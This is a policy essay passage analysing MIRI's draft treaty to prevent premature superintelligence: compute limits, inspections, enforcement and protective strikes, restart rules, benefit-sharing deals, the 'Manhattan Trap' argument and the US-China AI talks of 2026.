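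Two American companies could accept less protection than two hostile states. A regulator they both accept could hold the records and repeat the computations, and neither company would have to worry about the other controlling the chip factory. Ansari argues that even between states, equipment should make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does. The United States and China could begin by counting chips, limiting the links between chips and protecting whistleblowers, then add recomputation once each country's experts had tried and failed to defeat it.

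## A treaty to stay below superintelligence: penalties and restarting

Inspectors can report that a country has trained a forbidden model, but they can't make the country stop. A treaty therefore also has to specify how other countries may respond, and when everyone may start training larger models again. MIRI's detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), tries to do both. It would halt the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades, because building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

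### Limits and founding members

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that safely, so the limits apply to the computing power used in training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
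| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be at a declared site. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

The ban starts far below today's frontier. The first-year cap in the rolling timetable's worked example was 500 times higher than the ban's threshold. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because training methods keep improving, by their assumption threefold each year. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would in two years match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today, enough to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes AI more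 capable or reduces the compute needed to train it.

Countries could keep using existing models, which was a smaller concession in 2025 than it is now. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model can do much of AI research, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train it, which requires more intrusive inspections. Anthropic's models are already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so a treaty signed today might need those inspections from the start.

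The United States and China would have to join first. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps two years before someone else caught up. The two countries would form an executive council, which could later admit others, and each would have a veto. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, could accept the rules without formally joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

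### From a question to an airstrike

A country that suspected a breach would go through up to four steps:

1. It notifies the accused country, which must reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, it asks the council for a challenge inspection. Once the council agrees, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in.
3. If the council finds a breach, it can impose extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
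4. Protective actions include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, countries should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

Inspectors could enter a suspected site about a week after the first complaint, whereas the dispute over the 9M729 missile lasted for years.

But the council acts only by consensus, and a breach by one of its two founding members would matter most. China could veto an inspection in China, and the United States could veto a finding that it had cheated. Each would still have its own intelligence services and inspectors at the other's declared sites, but those inspectors couldn't enter a secret data centre. A member may take protective actions on "credible evidence" without approval, and the council reviews them afterwards, when the attacker could veto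 any criticism. In a dispute, the two leading countries would have few options between asking for an explanation and acting alone. One possible remedy, based on the snapback rule in the Iran agreement, is to let an inspection go ahead unless both council members vote to stop it.

The draft tries to keep protective actions limited. The attacker must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and may not seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed might well break its promise not to retaliate.

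### Punishing a country that has already won

Cutting off a country's chip supply would do little to stop a project that already has enough chips. The United States also has much less left to withhold from China, because it already restricts China's access to advanced chips. It tightened those restrictions just before Trump met Xi in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States could relax them in return for China's compliance. That would give China something to lose, but the extra chips would also help it build a stronger secret project.

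Sanctions have a poor record against a determined government. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Sanctions would be even weaker against a country that had won the AI race. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that sanctions and a damaged reputation don't matter to a state that can gain decisive power over its rivals by breaking an agreement.

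Suppose that a secret project would gain a country *G*, and that the others have a chance *p* of stopping it in time. If they do, the cheat gains nothing and pays a penalty *P*. If they don't, it keeps *G* and nobody can make it pay. Cheating is then unprofitable only if *pP* is at least (1 − *p*)*G*, or

*P* ≥ *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If *G* is 100, the penalty must be at least 11 when *p* is 90%, 100 when it is 50%, and 400 when it is 20%. Threatening a harsher penalty for cheating discovered after the cheat has won adds no deterrence, because nobody could carry it out. A penalty has to take effect before the cheat wins, or be one that even a winner can't avoid, such as losing chips that another country already holds.

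Disabling the project could meet the first of these conditions. The draft makes this easier by gathering chips at known sites, where other countries could watch them and, if necessary, destroy them. Forethought compares this vulnerability to the one preserved by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that neither superpower could attack without risking retaliation. The threat is weaker against a hidden or heavily protected project. It also stops working once the project succeeds, and a country that has already lost may see no point in retaliating. Forethought suggests that each side could let an AI system retaliate automatically, but this carries the same risk of false alarms as other automatic penalties.

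### When the accusation is wrong

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has a secret project. An intelligence agency sees a suspicious pattern of electricity use that would appear 80% of the time if the project existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. In 1,000 cases with these odds, there would be 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so the chance that the project exists is only about 30%. A country that attacked on this evidence would be wrong about seven times out of ten. If inspectors who would find a real project 90% of the time visited first and found nothing, the chance would fall to about 4%.

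Waiting for inspectors is therefore very valuable, but a country that thinks its rival is days from building superintelligence may attack without waiting. The rival might then see the attack as the start of a war, or as an attempt to win the race by destroying its data centres. The second suspicion could be correct, since a country that was behind could use a false accusation as an excuse to cripple the leader.

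The draft makes this danger worse by presuming that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This spares the accuser from proving intent, but it could turn an accounting error into grounds for a protective action. The requirement that actions be proportionate offers some protection, though a longer mandatory wait for small overruns would offer more.

### Who restarts first

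The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. The conditions might also include strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project.

The articles on training limits, amendments and withdrawal set no date or order for restarting. A lasting change to the limits needs the consent of both the United States and China, so neither could legally restart alone. But if both restarted on the same day, the one with more chips would still finish first, as in the rolling timetable. To cross together, they could raise the limit in steps or build the new model jointly. In a joint project neither would go first, but they would have to agree on who controlled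 the result.

The vetoes also let the country that expects to lose block a restart. It might use its veto to gain time to catch up or to get a share of the proceeds. The other country could threaten to leave, but withdrawal requires a year's notice, and a departing country must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment and would remain open to protective actions. A superpower might ignore these duties. As a restart approached, each country would have less future cooperation to lose by cheating, a weakness shared by the last step of a disarmament timetable.

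### Sharing the gains before anyone knows who will lead

A country sure of a share would have less reason to cheat or block a restart. In Forethought's main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of winning decisive power. Each now controls 10 units of resources. The winner would control 10,000 and the loser 1. If both value every tenfold increase equally, each would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Agreeing beforehand to split the total evenly would give each 5,000.

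The prize for crossing first can be measured by how many tenfold increases separate the loser's outcome from the winner's. Without a deal, that number is 4, so the winner's outcome is 10,000 times the loser's. If there is a deal, the number depends on whether the countries expect the winner to share.

| Chance that the rival would share if it won | Prize for a country that would share | Prize for a country that would keep everything |
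|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 3.7 | 4.0 |

A credible deal therefore removes most of the prize, even for a country that plans to cheat, because going from 5,000 units to 10,000 matters much less to that country than going from 1 to 5,000. The deal has almost no such effect if nobody believes in it.

This result depends on how governments value resources. A government that valued every unit equally would be indifferent between the gamble and the deal. One that wanted to dominate its rival, or feared being dominated, might care little about its share of the wealth.

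Such a deal has to come early. In Forethought's example, an even split appeals to both countries only while each thinks its chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Once a country is nearly certain to win, it would rather compete for the whole prize than split it.

The hardest part is enforcing penalties against a country that has already come out ahead. The countries could grow in step, so that no single breach would be decisive and each could retaliate against small ones. This would fail if one country could build a decisive technology in secret. They could also limit the first deal to a few decades, as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, but they might then race to be stronger before renegotiating. Forethought's more speculative idea is a joint military force run by AI systems that both countries helped design. Whoever captured that force would win everything,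 so both countries would need extraordinary confidence in its design. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some combination of these methods could work, but considers deals between major powers the least tractable of the agreements it examines.

### Is racing self-defeating?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the assumptions of those who favour an American race to superintelligence to argue against it. If the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

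Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is the better choice if a country thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

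They also show why a country might race despite the danger. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control. They would then choose to race. A treaty that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse that choice.

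Supporters of a race doubt that a treaty could do this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance" over those without it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get artificial general intelligence first. On this view, the United States would give up a lead that protects democracy if it signed a treaty, and an authoritarian government could cheat more easily because it has no free press and can silence whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up the lead. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

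This is a strong argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one against a treaty that also binds China, since a race may also end with China in front. It does support strict inspection, and the draft's vetoes are a real weakness here. Katzke and Futerman's case also has a gap, because they expect inspectors to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, but companies now sell models that also help build their successors. Their argument also requires both governments to believe the danger is real.

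### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, starting in Beijing in May. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. Five days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline.

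Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. At their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance. They discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that their disputes over AI chips and export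 controls remained unresolved.

The hotline could reduce the risk of a false accusation by letting one government ask the other about suspicious activity at once, though it would have to take its rival's word for the answer. None of the announced measures limits training, requires chip counts, allows inspections or sets a penalty. Scher and colleagues outline six stages leading up to their treaty and beyond it. Stage two includes a secure channel, yearly confidential disclosures about powerful systems and advance notice of major training runs. Of these three, the two governments have announced only the channel. An incident alert is a poor substitute for advance notice, because a country could secretly cross a capability threshold without having any accident to report.
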